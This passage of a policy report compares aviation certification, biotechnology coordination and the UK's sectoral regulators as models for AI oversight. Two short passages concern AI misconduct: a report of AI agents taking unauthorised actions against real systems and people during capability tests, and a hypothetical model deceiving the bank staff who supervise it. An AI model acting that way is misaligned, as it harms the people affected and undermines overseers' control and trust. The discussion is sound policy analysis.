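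In December 2018, between the two crashes, the FAA estimated in a risk analysis that without a fix the MAX fleet would suffer about 15 fatal crashes over some 45 years. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. A later audit by the Department of Transportation's Inspector General, reported by HSToday, found that the FAA's steps after the accidents broadly followed its usual process for assessing risk. China grounded the MAX on 11 March 2019, and the FAA did so two days later. The FAA kept it grounded for 20 months, until Boeing had changed MCAS to compare both sensors and act only once per event. It also required pilots to train in a simulator.

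Democratic staff on the House committee investigated the 737 MAX for 18 months. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressure, faulty design assumptions, a culture of concealment and "conflicted representation" among the causes they identified. The last refers to Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA. The staff also accused the FAA of regulatory capture. In a Republican-led inquiry, Senate Commerce Committee staff found that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests while the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again, and that senior FAA officials may have obstructed the Inspector General's review.

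The Inspector General's 2021 report is more troubling in one respect, because it found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues* reports that FAA guidance dealt poorly with new technology in existing aircraft models, and that the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Deception by Boeing employees partly explains the FAA's incomplete understanding, but the same process could have produced it even if the employees had been honest.

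### The 2020 Act and the door plug

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, less than 22 months after the second crash. By comparison, it has been trying to pass a law on automated vehicles since 2017. The Act kept delegation but changed its terms:

- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can operate critical flight controls without a pilot's command, including how it can fail, and must report later changes.
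- Before delegating a finding on a critical design feature, the FAA must check the assumptions about how pilots will react.
- The FAA approves the individual employees who act for it, and a company manager who interferes with their work faces penalties.
- Manufacturers must run a safety management system, a formal process for finding and reducing hazards.

These provisions closely address the MCAS failures, but many of them needed further work by the FAA. In February 2021 the Inspector General concluded that "much work remains" (Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform*). The FAA did not issue its rule on safety management systems until April 2024, and it gave companies up to three years to comply, so the duty was still being phased in during 2026. Congress also softened one requirement. The Act barred the FAA from certifying airliners without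 a modern crew-alerting system after a two-year deadline, but in December 2022 Congress exempted two further versions of the MAX, on condition that Boeing added other safety features.

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that covers an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug for a repair and put it back without the four bolts that held it in place, and Boeing had no record of the job. The failure was in manufacturing, whereas the 2020 Act was mostly about design. But the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents, blamed the FAA's ineffective oversight of the factory as well as Boeing's poor training and supervision. In October 2024 the Inspector General also found the FAA's methods for catching Boeing's production problems ineffective.

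The 2020 Act made it punishable to put pressure on delegated staff, but it did not stop the pressure. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million over violations that included some related to the door plug. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX that the member had judged non-compliant, so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. Two weeks later the FAA said it would let Boeing resume issuing some of the final airworthiness certificates for individual aircraft, a task the agency had taken back after the crashes.

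The FAA's 2024 funding law extended parts of the 2020 Act and ordered an independent study of the future of type certification. In testimony to the House, the FAA welcomed the extension and a new requirement for annual training of delegated staff. Training can help employees recognise undue pressure, but it doesn't change who decides on their promotion.

### Reports that go to NASA

Aviation also has a way to learn of mistakes before they kill anyone. It began with the crash of TWA Flight 514 on 1 December 1974. On the approach to Dulles Airport near Washington, the crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn pilots at other airlines.

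The FAA set up a voluntary safety reporting programme in 1975 and soon handed its operation to NASA, which is not a regulator. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognised that its own enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the scheme. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976 and accepts reports from pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics. NASA's analysts, many of them pilots or retired controllers, remove names and other identifying details. NASA returns the strip of the form that bears the reporter's name as a receipt and normally keeps no copy.

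The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) promises not to use these reports in enforcement. A reporter who broke a rule can also escape a fine or licence suspension, though the FAA may still record the violation. To qualify, the reporter must meet four conditions:

- The violation was not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the person is unfit for the job.
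- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it.

The immunity is narrow. The FAA can investigate a violation it learns about from another source, and NASA passes on reports of crimes and accidents with the names attached.

The system has received more than 2.3 million reports and now usually gets over 10,000 a month, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). It received 8,846 in February 2026, more than half of them from airline and air-taxi pilots. NASA has sent out over 8,150 safety alerts since 1976, about one for every 280 reports. The reports have also contributed to lasting changes, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential activity during critical phases of flight.

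Reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System are voluntary, so their number doesn't measure how often a problem occurs. NASA also can't order anyone to fix a problem. In November 2018, between the two MAX crashes, an American captain used the system to complain that the aircraft's manual was "almost criminally insufficient", but the FAA grounded the MAX only after the second crash.

An AI incident-reporting system would need different protections from aviation's. Pilots report incidents partly because the waiver makes the FAA less likely to suspend their licences. AI engineers have no such licence and are more likely to fear being fired or sued by their employer, so leniency from a regulator would offer them little protection. Anonymity would also be harder to preserve. Thousands of similar flights take place each day, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a detailed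 account of an unusual test run could identify both the company and the team.

### Machine learning in the cockpit

Most flight software today contains no machine learning. Engineers specify what it must do, trace each requirement through the code and test that the same input always gives the same result. Much of a neural network's behaviour comes from training data, so engineers may be unable to trace a particular decision to any line of code. Corrigan and colleagues point out that the FAA's software certification does not consider the quality of training data.

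The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. A model that learns in flight raises the same problem as medical software that changes after approval. The roadmap's other principles include working incrementally and using industry standards. They also include not personifying AI, which helps keep responsibility with the people who design and operate it. The roadmap guides the agency's work but does not by itself give manufacturers a way to get a neural network certified.

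Europe has drafted more detailed requirements. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by its relation to the human user, from Level 0, which automates information and plays no part in decisions, to Level 3, where systems may operate with little or no human intervention. EASA (2026) told Asian and Pacific regulators that the amount of evidence should depend on the safety risk and on how far people rely on the system. A tool may need no separate approval if somebody fully and independently verifies its output, but it should have approval if its output goes unchecked into safety work. EASA also warns that merely placing a human "in the loop", as the MAX pilots were, is not enough.

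In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act. Bailey (2025) reports in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that the agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to write this general framework into the rules for particular parts of aviation. EASA published a further draft of its technical guidance in June 2026. An outside statute thus gave a specialist regulator a reason to write new rules but left much of the technical content to that regulator.

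### The case for existing powers

Corrigan and colleagues argue that the FAA needs no new statute for AI in aircraft because it already certifies every onboard system, whatever the technology, licenses pilots and approves their training. They expect most other agencies' existing powers to cover AI too, and they think using those powers would be faster than waiting years for Congress to create and staff a new agency. They also think it would be easier to teach aviation experts about AI than to teach AI experts about aviation.

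Corrigan and Daniels's legal case for aviation in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Don't Reinvent the Wheel to Govern AI* is strong. Congress expressly told the FAA to set minimum safety standards for aircraft, engines and appliances, so the FAA is less exposed to *Loper Bright* than an agency that relies on vague statutory wording. Corrigan and Daniels concede that the ruling's effect on other regulators was unclear.

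Corrigan and colleagues do not establish whether the FAA can use its powers well. The agency had full authority over MCAS, which was far simpler than a neural network, and still failed to understand it. They doubt that the FAA employs the experts it needs, and they say its joint work with NASA on certifying AI has gone slowly. That weakens the claim about speed, since the power to regulate today is of limited use to an agency that won't know what to require for several years. Their confidence about other regulators also rests mainly on aviation, which is unusual because few agencies can keep a product out of use until they approve it. They accept that some general-purpose chatbots may fall outside every agency's remit.

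### What delegation implies for AI developers

Frontier AI developers test their own models, but no US agency has delegated that job to them, because none has a general power to approve a model. The FAA, by contrast, can reject a finding by a Boeing employee, take back the task or refuse the certificate. A law that only required AI developers to test their own models would create the same conflict of interest as in aviation without giving any agency comparable authority. Independent auditors would not be the developer's employees, though the developer might still pay them.

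The history of MCAS suggests the most important duty would be to report changes. An unchanged model becomes riskier when its developer gives it more access, as with AI agents in banks. Earlier test results are then a poor guide to the new risk, just as an assessment of MCAS at 0.6 degrees was a poor guide to its risk at 2.5. The reports would also have to reach the officials who relied on the earlier results, since telling the FAA's flight-test staff about MCAS did not inform the officials deciding on pilot training.

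An AI regulator could reasonably delegate routine checks and keep the new and dangerous ones for itself, but it would need expertise to tell them apart, and agencies usually delegate because they are short of experts. In aviation, a company engineer can check a part against detailed standards. An AI tester often has to decide what counts as safe as well as whether the model meets that standard, and may have to do so a week before a planned release. Delegating that judgement would give the developer much of the regulator's job, so the agency would need enough technical staff to repeat the most important tests and to hear from testers whose managers want a different answer.

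## Biotechnology: forty years of executive coordination without a new statute

Congress has written no law for genetic engineering like the aviation laws under which the FAA certifies aircraft. Since 1986, the FDA, the Department of Agriculture (USDA) and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) have divided oversight among themselves, using older laws on drugs, plant pests, pesticides and chemicals. They follow the Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology, which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) issued. Presidents of both parties have revised the framework, but Congress has never replaced it with a statute.

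### How the White House divided the work

In the spring of 1984 the Reagan administration formed a working group on genetic engineering. Scientists could now move a gene from one species into another, and the group had to decide whether laws written for conventional products were adequate. The group published a proposal that December, and the final text, OSTP's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986), followed on 26 June 1986. The framework assigned each product to the agency that already regulated products with the same use, and named a lead agency where two agencies' responsibilities overlapped.

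| Agency | Main laws | Products |
|---|---|---|
| FDA | Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | Food, medicines, medical devices, animal drugs |
| USDA | Plant Quarantine Act of 1912, Federal Plant Pest Act of 1957 | Plants, and organisms that could harm them |
| EPA | Federal pesticide law, Toxic Substances Control Act | Microbes used as pesticides, and other microbes that combine genes from different genera |

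The working group did not ask Congress for a new law, partly because existing laws could protect the public sooner and give companies more certainty. A single statute also looked impractical, because genetic engineering could produce a vaccine, a crop or a pesticide, and different agencies already regulated each of them. The group saw the new methods as an extension of older breeding techniques that could yield similar or identical products. It also did not want to hold back an infant industry. A White House statement kept by the Reagan Library (1986) stressed that the United States led the world in biotechnology and that the plan would help its companies compete.

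The group was right about speed. USDA issued its first binding rule on engineered organisms in June 1987, about three years after the group began work.

The coordination was weak. The Biotechnology Science Coordinating Committee, made up of senior officials from the agencies, was responsible for keeping their scientific reviews consistent. According to Hoffmann (1989), it was purely advisory and had less power than the board the White House first proposed. The committee wrote common definitions of the organisms that needed review, but each agency adopted them only as far as its own statutes allowed. The agencies did not share a definition of "release into the environment". A House bill described in Pink Sheet's *Biotechnology Good Manufacturing and Laboratory Practice Guidelines* would have written the committee into law, but the bill never passed.

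The framework also covered experiments, before there was a product to sell. Laboratories with federal grants had to follow safety guidelines from the National Institutes of Health or equivalent agricultural guidelines, and a few kinds of experiment needed individual approval. Privately funded laboratories could request the same review for contained experiments but did not have to. Frontier AI developers mostly pay for their own research, so a government that copied this arrangement could not enforce it by withholding grants.

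### What each revision changed

OSTP expected the framework to evolve, and the White House has revisited it several times. The 1992 update followed a long argument over which organisms needed review. It told agencies to set oversight according to a product's risk and where it would be released, regardless of the technique used to make it. In May 2000 President Clinton ordered a six-month assessment of the environmental rules for agricultural biotechnology. CEQ and OSTP, the White House offices that carried it out, said it was meant partly to build consumer confidence.

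The next full update began with a White House memorandum of 2 July 2015, described in OSTP's *Clarifying Current Roles and Responsibilities Described in the Coordinated Framework*. Food Business News reported that OSTP thought the system still protected health and the environment, but said that scientific advances since 1992 had changed the products and that the rules had become complex. The update, released in January 2017, explained which agency reviewed what and did not change any agency's legal powers.

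In June 2019 President Trump ordered agencies to match their rules for agricultural biotechnology to the risk, and to stop treating similar products differently only because developers had used different methods. Four years later the three agencies published a plain-language guide to the framework, according to a USDA notice in the Federal Register (2026). The framework was then 37 years old, and developers still needed help working out which agency to approach.

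### A salmon reviewed as an animal drug

AquAdvantage is an Atlantic salmon with an added growth-hormone gene from the Chinook salmon. A stretch of DNA from another fish, the ocean pout, keeps the gene active all year, so the salmon reaches market size in roughly half the usual time. OSTP's 1986 chart made USDA the lead agency for "plants and animals" and involved the FDA only where food was concerned. But the FDA's statute defines drugs to include articles, other than food, intended to affect the structure or function of an animal's body. The FDA reasoned that the inserted DNA was such an article and set out this theory in guidance in 2009. The developer, AquaBounty, had opened its file with the agency in 1995.

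The FDA approved the salmon on 19 November 2015, after 20 years, some of which AquaBounty spent on its own studies. Drug law suited the part of the review in which the agency had to decide whether the added DNA was safe for the fish, whether it worked as claimed and whether people could safely eat the result, but it was much less suited to the environmental question. Opponents feared that escaped fish would breed or compete with wild salmon, and AquaBounty responded by raising sterile females in tanks on land. In 2019 a federal judge in California agreed that the FDA could regulate the fish as a drug. A year later he ruled that the agency had not properly assessed what would happen if the fish escaped, but he left the approval in force.

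Meanwhile, Congress had used a spending law to block sales until the FDA dealt with labelling, and the agency kept the fish out of the country until March 2019. American sales began in 2021. In December 2024 AquaBounty announced that it would stop farming fish.

This was conversion in Mahoney and Thelen's sense. It gave the FDA real power over a product that legislators had not foreseen, but it also required specialists in animal drugs to answer a question about wild fish.

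### Plants that fell outside the pest test

USDA had the opposite problem because its legal theory covered too little. Its 1987 rule treated an engineered plant as a possible plant pest if the developer had used a plant pest to make it. Most developers at the time delivered new genes with *Agrobacterium*, a soil bacterium that causes tumours in plants, after disabling the part that causes disease. The finished crop could not spread the disease, but the rule still covered it.

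A developer could avoid the rule by changing the method. A gene gun, for example, fires tiny metal particles coated with DNA into plant cells and needs no bacterium. In July 2011 USDA told Scotts Miracle-Gro that the rule gave it no authority over a herbicide-tolerant Kentucky bluegrass made with a gene gun and without DNA from a plant pest. If Scotts had used *Agrobacterium* to deliver the same gene, the grass would have come under review.

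Gene editing widened the gap, because it can change a plant's own DNA without leaving foreign material behind. In April 2016 USDA applied the same reasoning to a white mushroom that a Pennsylvania State University scientist had edited with CRISPR to brown more slowly. The mushroom contained no introduced DNA and USDA had no reason to think it was a plant pest, so it needed no permit. That result was probably sensible, but USDA reached it without asking whether the new trait was risky, and it would have had to treat a more worrying trait the same way.

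A legal trigger tied to a technique becomes less useful as developers change techniques. Rules for frontier AI that apply only above a training compute threshold have a similar weakness, because a developer may reach the same capability with less compute.

The Plant Protection Act of 2000 gave USDA a way to close part of the gap. It combined the old plant laws and broadened the definition of a "noxious weed" to include plants that could harm public health or the environment. USDA did not build this power into its rule on engineered organisms. Its separate weed rules list whole species or varieties, so it could not restrict an engineered grass as a weed without restricting the ordinary grass too.

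### Sixteen years to write a rule, and a court order that undid it

USDA announced in January 2004 that it would reconsider its rule. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Summary Judgment* (2024) recounts what followed. In 2005 USDA's inspector general urged it to use its authority over noxious weeds. After engineered genes turned up in conventional crops, Congress told USDA in 2008 to improve its records and its controls over unauthorised releases. USDA proposed a new rule that year, received more than 88,000 comments and withdrew the proposal in 2015. It proposed another rule in January 2017, arguing that a review confined to pest risk could not identify all the dangers and that harmful plants might escape regulation entirely. It withdrew that proposal ten months later, after commenters said the rule would hinder innovation.

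USDA's third attempt became final on 18 May 2020. The rule based oversight on a plant's new trait and how the trait worked, rather than on whether the developer had used a plant pest. It exempted plants that conventional breeding could have produced and combinations of plant, trait and mechanism that USDA had already found harmless. It did not use USDA's authority over weeds, which the agency had twice proposed to use.

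Farming and environmental groups sued. On 2 December 2024 Judge James Donato struck down the rule because USDA had not adequately explained two decisions. It had abandoned its plan to use its authority over noxious weeds without addressing the problems it had identified in 2017. It had also based the exemption for conventional breeding on the assumption that conventionally bred plants carry acceptable risks, without acknowledging a 2002 National Academy of Sciences study that rejected this assumption.

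The judge cited *Loper Bright* and held that the Plant Protection Act left USDA free to decide whether to use its power to regulate weeds. He did not find that USDA lacked the authority to write the rule. He also upheld its decision not to require field-test data, because on that point USDA had discussed the contrary evidence and explained why it disagreed. An express delegation therefore protects an agency only if the agency also gives reasons for changing its policy, which is harder after 16 years of conflicting proposals.

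The order applied only from that day, partly because USDA had already exempted at least 99 plants. The 1987 approach, as later amended, came back into force. *Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations*, a notice from APHIS, the USDA service that runs the programme, shows that officials restarted permits in January 2025, the simpler notification process in February and petitions for exemption in March. Decisions APHIS had issued before the ruling stayed valid.

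### Starting again in 2026

In May 2026 USDA asked the public whether it should keep treating engineered organisms differently from conventional ones. The agency said that decades of reviews had revealed no distinct set of risks, and it raised the possibility of regulating engineered organisms under the general rules for plant pests. In *Request for information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026), the Weed Science Society of America opposed that move until the officials who run the general rules have a transparent, science-based procedure of their own. USDA had also planned to propose new exemptions in July but had published nothing by 3 August, according to National Law Review's *USDA’s 2026 Unified Agenda Includes Biobased Product and Biotechnology Rulemakings* (2026).

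USDA is still clearing products under the restored system. On 28 August 2026 it deregulated an American chestnut engineered to tolerate blight, according to Mondaq's *USDA Deregulates American Chestnut Genetically Engineered For Enhanced Blight Tolerance*. In November it invited comments on petitions for an insect-resistant corn and for a soybean that makes cow's milk proteins. Duane Morris' *Milk-Protein Soybeans And Fern-Derived Insect Resistance* (2026) notes that many in the industry find the old petition process more burdensome than the rule the court struck down.

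The framework divides oversight of a product such as the soybean between agencies. In its petition review, USDA assesses whether the plant poses a pest risk. The FDA handles questions about what is in the food, which would matter far more to somebody with a milk allergy.

### Whether coordination worked

In the framework's favor, engineered crops reached farms within about a decade of its publication, and USDA says its long experience with them has revealed no special danger. That experience is weaker evidence than it sounds, because USDA's reviewers were looking for plant-pest risk, a kind of review USDA itself had called insufficient in 2017. Engineered crops have also caused commercial harm. In 2006, unapproved engineered LibertyLink rice turned up in the American rice supply and disrupted exports, and Bayer later agreed to pay growers up to $750 million.

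A better defence of executive coordination is that a statute might have become just as outdated. Legislators in 1986 would probably have defined genetic engineering by the techniques of the day. The European Union did legislate, and in 2018 its highest court ruled that gene-edited plants fell under a 2001 directive written for older methods. Davies (2026) reports in *EU passes gene editing regulation* that the EU adopted streamlined approvals for such plants only in June 2026, eight years after the ruling. The American arrangement was quick to set up, but it has been very hard to update. USDA began revising its own rule in 2004 and was still applying the old one in November 2026, almost 23 years later.

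Coordination could not remove the gaps and overlaps that came from the statutes. An insect-resistant crop can need USDA review as a possible plant pest and EPA review for the insecticide it produces. One of the exemptions USDA planned in 2026 would cover plants and microbes that the EPA already regulates, so it could reduce this overlap without a new law. USDA officials have increasingly acknowledged that microbes for use on farms have no harmonised route to approval, according to National Law Review's *USDA Seeks Input on Future Biotechnology Regulation* (2026), and developers are unsure what will trigger a review or what data they must supply. The gap over weeds, by contrast, arose because USDA chose not to use a power Congress had given it. OSTP could encourage USDA to act but could not write the rule on its behalf.

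### Calls for a stronger coordinator

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which Congress had created, took up the problem in April 2025. It held more than 1,800 consultations and was mainly concerned about competition from China. NSCEB's *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025) called for a National Biotechnology Coordination Office among its first recommendations. The commission also wanted simpler routes to market for familiar products. The day after the report came out, the commission's four members from Congress introduced a bill to create the office, as the National Law Review reported. The commission said in a January 2026 paper that the regulatory system rested on laws that "predate biotechnology", according to the National Law Review's *NSCEB Paper Outlines Policy Options to Modernize Oversight of Biotechnology Products* (2026).

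In November 2026 the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, the industry's trade body, was still asking for a White House Office of Biotechnology. BioSpace's *BIO pitches US plan to beat China in biotech ‘space race’* (2026) says the office would write a national strategy and coordinate policy, with the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Office as one of its models. An office with a permanent staff could press agencies to finish overdue rules and settle some disputes between them. The FDA would still have to review the next genetically engineered fish as an animal drug unless Congress also amended the underlying laws.

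## The United Kingdom: existing regulators with a central coordinating function

The White House divided biotechnology among three existing agencies and gave their coordinator no power over them. In March 2023 the British government chose a similar arrangement for AI. Its white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), asked existing regulators to apply five principles in their own fields, while a central function in government looked for risks that none of them covered. It ruled out a new AI regulator and, at first, any new law.

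### Principles without a statute

The principles are safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and contestability, meaning that people can challenge a harmful decision made with AI. Ministers wanted regulation to depend on how people use AI rather than on the technology. For example, a chatbot poses little risk when it summarises an article but could injure someone when it gives medical advice. Ministers also argued that rigid legal duties could hold back innovation and make it harder to respond to later advances.

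The white paper illustrated the plan with a hypothetical recruitment company whose software shortlists job applicants. Several regulators have an interest in such a company, including the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law. Under the plan, they could issue joint guidance on what the company should tell applicants, how it should check for bias and how a rejected applicant could object. The company would then have one document to follow instead of several. But the principles gave applicants no new rights or routes to redress.

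Ministers accepted that some problems would need legislation. Their example was self-driving vehicles, for which Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act the following year.

### What the centre could ask for

The central function would keep a register of AI risks across the economy, look out for new ones, monitor whether the principles were working and identify regulators that lacked the powers or skills to apply them. It would also cover unlikely but extreme dangers, including existential risks from artificial general intelligence. If a serious risk fell outside every regulator's remit, the central function would propose a remedy, such as widening one regulator's remit.

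The government "expected" regulators to apply the principles, publish guidance and work together where their remits overlapped. The white paper gave the centre no power to order a regulator to do any of this. The centre could issue guidance to regulators, bring them together and advise ministers, but a regulator that disagreed or had other priorities could carry on as before.

Some regulators told the government that they might lack the legal basis to consider the principles at all. A regulator gets its purposes and powers from statute, and a company can challenge a decision that rests on some other purpose. Regulators could therefore ignore the principles, but risked being taken to court if they applied them.

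Ministers proposed to solve this later by placing regulators under a statutory duty to have "due regard" to the principles. A regulator would have to show that it had considered each principle, but could still decide that its sector needed no action. The duty would have given regulators a legal justification for acting on the principles without requiring much of those reluctant to do so. The government said it would introduce the duty when parliamentary time allowed, unless the voluntary approach worked, but the duty has not become law.

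The plan ran late even without legislation. According to JD Supra's *The UK's New AI Proposals* (2023), the government intended to respond to its consultation within six months of the white paper and to arrange partners for the first central functions within a year. The response came on 6 February 2024, more than ten months after the white paper.

The response came with a £100 million package for AI innovation and regulation, of which £10 million was for regulators' AI skills (Kowalski and Mackenzie, 2024). The £10 million was meant to pay for research and practical tools, such as new ways to examine AI systems, according to Electronic Specifier's *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen global AI leadership* (2024). At least 13 British regulators have remits that touch on AI, and an equal split among 13 would have given each about £770,000, enough for a small team for a few years.

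### What the regulators produced

In February 2024 ministers also asked the main regulators to publish their plans for AI by the end of April. Much of what the regulators published explained how their existing powers already covered the principles. The FCA, for example, matched each principle to rules that financial firms already had to follow, and the ICO pointed out that the principles closely resembled those in data protection law. This helped companies that did not know which rules applied to them. But it did not extend any regulator's remit, and companies that already complied had little reason to change anything.

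The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) dealt more directly with the AI industry. In its 2024 review of foundation models, the large models on which other companies build products, it undertook to monitor partnerships between companies to understand how the market was developing. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found no other competition authority in its survey with a comparable role in assessing large-scale risks from AI. The CMA could monitor these partnerships because competition law applies to AI developers as it does to other businesses, but that law gives it no authority over whether a model is safe.

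Some regulators were already cooperating before the white paper. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum brings together the CMA, the FCA, the ICO and Ofcom, the communications regulator. By 2023 it had published discussion papers on the benefits and harms of algorithms and on how to audit them, and was developing a joint advice service. The service opened in April 2024 as a one-year pilot called the AI and Digital Hub. A company whose product fell under more than one of the four regulators could submit a question to them jointly and receive a single informal answer. That saves the company time, but most of the regulators concerned with AI are not members of the forum. The government noted in the white paper that the forum was not designed to run the central functions.

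The Regulatory Innovation Office, which opened in October 2024 within the government's science and technology department, instead tries to get new products to market faster by pressing regulators to update old rules and shorten approvals. AI in healthcare was one of its first priorities, and it has helped to fund the MHRA's AI Airlock. The office has no regulatory powers of its own. An office like this can help with slow approvals, but it is less useful where no approval is required, as with the release of a frontier model.

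In February 2026, regulators told a parliamentary committee that they still needed more funding and closer cooperation to deal with harms from AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026). They also warned that legal powers alone would not be enough. A small regulator would also need staff who could examine a model, which a new statute would not by itself provide.

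### The AI Security Institute

The government had more success when it built expertise at the centre. In April 2023, less than a month after the white paper, it announced a taskforce on foundation models with an initial £100 million, ten times what it later offered the regulators to develop their skills. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to emphasise threats such as cyberattacks and weapons.

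The Institute's staff test what frontier models can do and try to break through their safeguards. They also measure "human uplift", meaning how much a model adds to what a person could already achieve, for instance in planning a biological attack. This is more informative than testing whether a model knows dangerous facts, some of which are available in any library. Human uplift testing is also rare, appearing in only two of the 136 provisions on evaluating AI that Schwab and colleagues collected, one from the Institute and one from the EU.

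In late 2024 the Institute and its American counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. The Institute was examining unreleased frontier models less than two years after it was announced, whereas Britain's automated vehicle law took about eight years to produce its first permits.

But according to Schwab and colleagues, companies choose which models to submit to the Institute, and it has no statutory mandate. It can't demand a model, insist on more time, delay a release or order a developer to fix a fault. Private evaluators such as METR, which also depend on voluntary access, say that access is inconsistent and that they get days rather than weeks for their tests, though a government institute may be able to negotiate better terms.

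Voluntary access has an advantage, because a developer may show more to a tester that cannot punish it. American pilots report their mistakes to NASA for a similar reason. But the FAA can ground an aircraft, and no British authority has an equivalent power over a frontier model. If the Institute found a dangerous ability a week before release, it would have to rely on persuasion.

Other countries have made the same choice. Schwab and colleagues counted eleven jurisdictions with a body that evaluates AI, and only the EU's AI Office could act on what it found. Governments can set up a testing institute quickly because it imposes no duties on companies and so needs no statute. Without a statute, ministers can also change its purpose or close it without asking Parliament. The Institute does well on speed and expertise, but it lacks legal force, and how long it lasts depends on who is in office.

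Testing also carries risks. In July 2026 the Institute and two frontier developers each reported that AI agents had taken unauthorised actions against real systems and people during capability tests. The Institute recorded 19 such events in ten evaluation runs. Any law that gave the Institute a right of access to more powerful models would therefore also need to set standards for containing them.

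### Where sectoral rules stop

Schwab and colleagues' survey helps to show whether Britain's reliance on sectoral regulators is unusual. They examined legislation, guidance and strategies in twenty jurisdictions, counting the EU as one, up to 30 July 2026. They looked for rules on general-purpose AI in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting and detecting dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. They call these jurisdictions "middle powers" because none hosts a frontier developer. That is debatable for Britain, since Google DeepMind is based in London, although an American company owns it.

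The survey included 101 relevant documents containing 382 provisions. Of those documents, 25 dealt with a single sector, such as finance or elections, and they contained 97 provisions, about a quarter of the total. These 25 documents came from only ten of the twenty jurisdictions. These figures probably understate how common the sectoral route is, because the survey left out older rules that apply to AI without addressing it specifically.

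The survey identified 144 public bodies with a role in governing AI, and nearly four in five of them existed before they acquired that role. Only nine were dedicated AI regulators, and five of those, including Britain's Institute, had no enforcement powers.

Sectoral guidance can be enforceable in practice. Financial regulators produced 21 of the provisions, all of them in guidance or similar documents rather than statutes. The researchers nevertheless classed 15 as enforceable, because the regulator that issued them had power over the firms it addressed. For instance, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates issued guidance on AI that is not formally binding, but a bank that ignores it risks losing its licence.

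The central bank has power over a bank because it licenses the bank, but it doesn't license the company that trained the bank's AI model. So it can tell the bank to test the model, monitor it or stop using it, but it cannot tell the developer to train it differently. Across the survey, 25 of the 97 sectoral provisions applied to AI providers. Only four of those were about evaluating the underlying model, and none of the four was enforceable.

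Existing reporting duties have a similar gap, because they depend on the kind of harm the original law was meant to catch. Suppose a model used by several banks begins to deceive the staff who supervise it. If no personal data leaks, no service fails and no suspicious payment goes through, the banks may have nothing they are required to report. Each bank might also treat the episode as a minor fault, even though the pattern across all of them would be alarming. The survey found no body anywhere responsible for combining such reports across models and developers.

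Sixteen of the survey's documents and 44 of its provisions were British. Twelve of the 44 provisions (27%) were in binding law, compared with 22% across the whole survey. But all twelve came from two statutes, the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and none placed a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model. Britain's one working provision on serious incidents called for companies to have procedures for reporting them but did not require any reports.

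These counts cover what documents contain, not what companies do. The researchers acknowledge that formally voluntary guidance can be powerful in practice. An expert told them that companies in Japan understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". They also excluded defence and national security, where a government may have unpublished arrangements with developers. The paper is a working draft, and its sample was not random. Its finding about Britain does not depend on the sample, however, since anyone can check whether the two statutes impose a duty on model developers.

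### The case for statutory backing

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies the social effects of AI, argued in October 2024 that voluntary arrangements would not be enough. Davies and Smakman (2024), in *New rules?*, compared AI with three fields that Britain already regulates by statute: medicines, financial services and carbon emissions. They wanted Parliament to keep the existing regulators, the central function and the safety institute, and to give all of them legal powers, secure resources and independence.

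Their main evidence was that industry-led schemes in those fields had not been a substitute for public regulators with enforcement powers. They thought regulators and independent bodies should lead the development of safety tests, because a company that designs its own test has an interest in passing it. They also warned against telling a safety regulator to promote growth, because they found that such secondary aims in medicines and finance could weaken safety without much benefit to the public. The government's white paper had asked regulators for something close to this, an approach that "promotes growth and innovation".

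Ministers' main reason for waiting was that they did not yet know enough to write good law. Davies and Smakman answered that Britain's other regulatory systems had not begun fully formed either, and that Parliament could create the powers first and let regulators develop the details as evidence came in. This is a good answer if the statute delegates enough, as the American statute on change control plans for medical devices did. A British statute that defined dangerous models by the technology of 2024 would have been harder to keep up to date.

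The government had also claimed that Britain could safely wait because its parliamentary system "reliably allows for" targeted measures when a problem emerges. A British government with a majority can pass a bill more easily than an American president can get one through Congress, but detailed rules may still have to follow. Much of the Automated Vehicles Act still lacked them two years after Parliament approved it.

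### The bill that has not come

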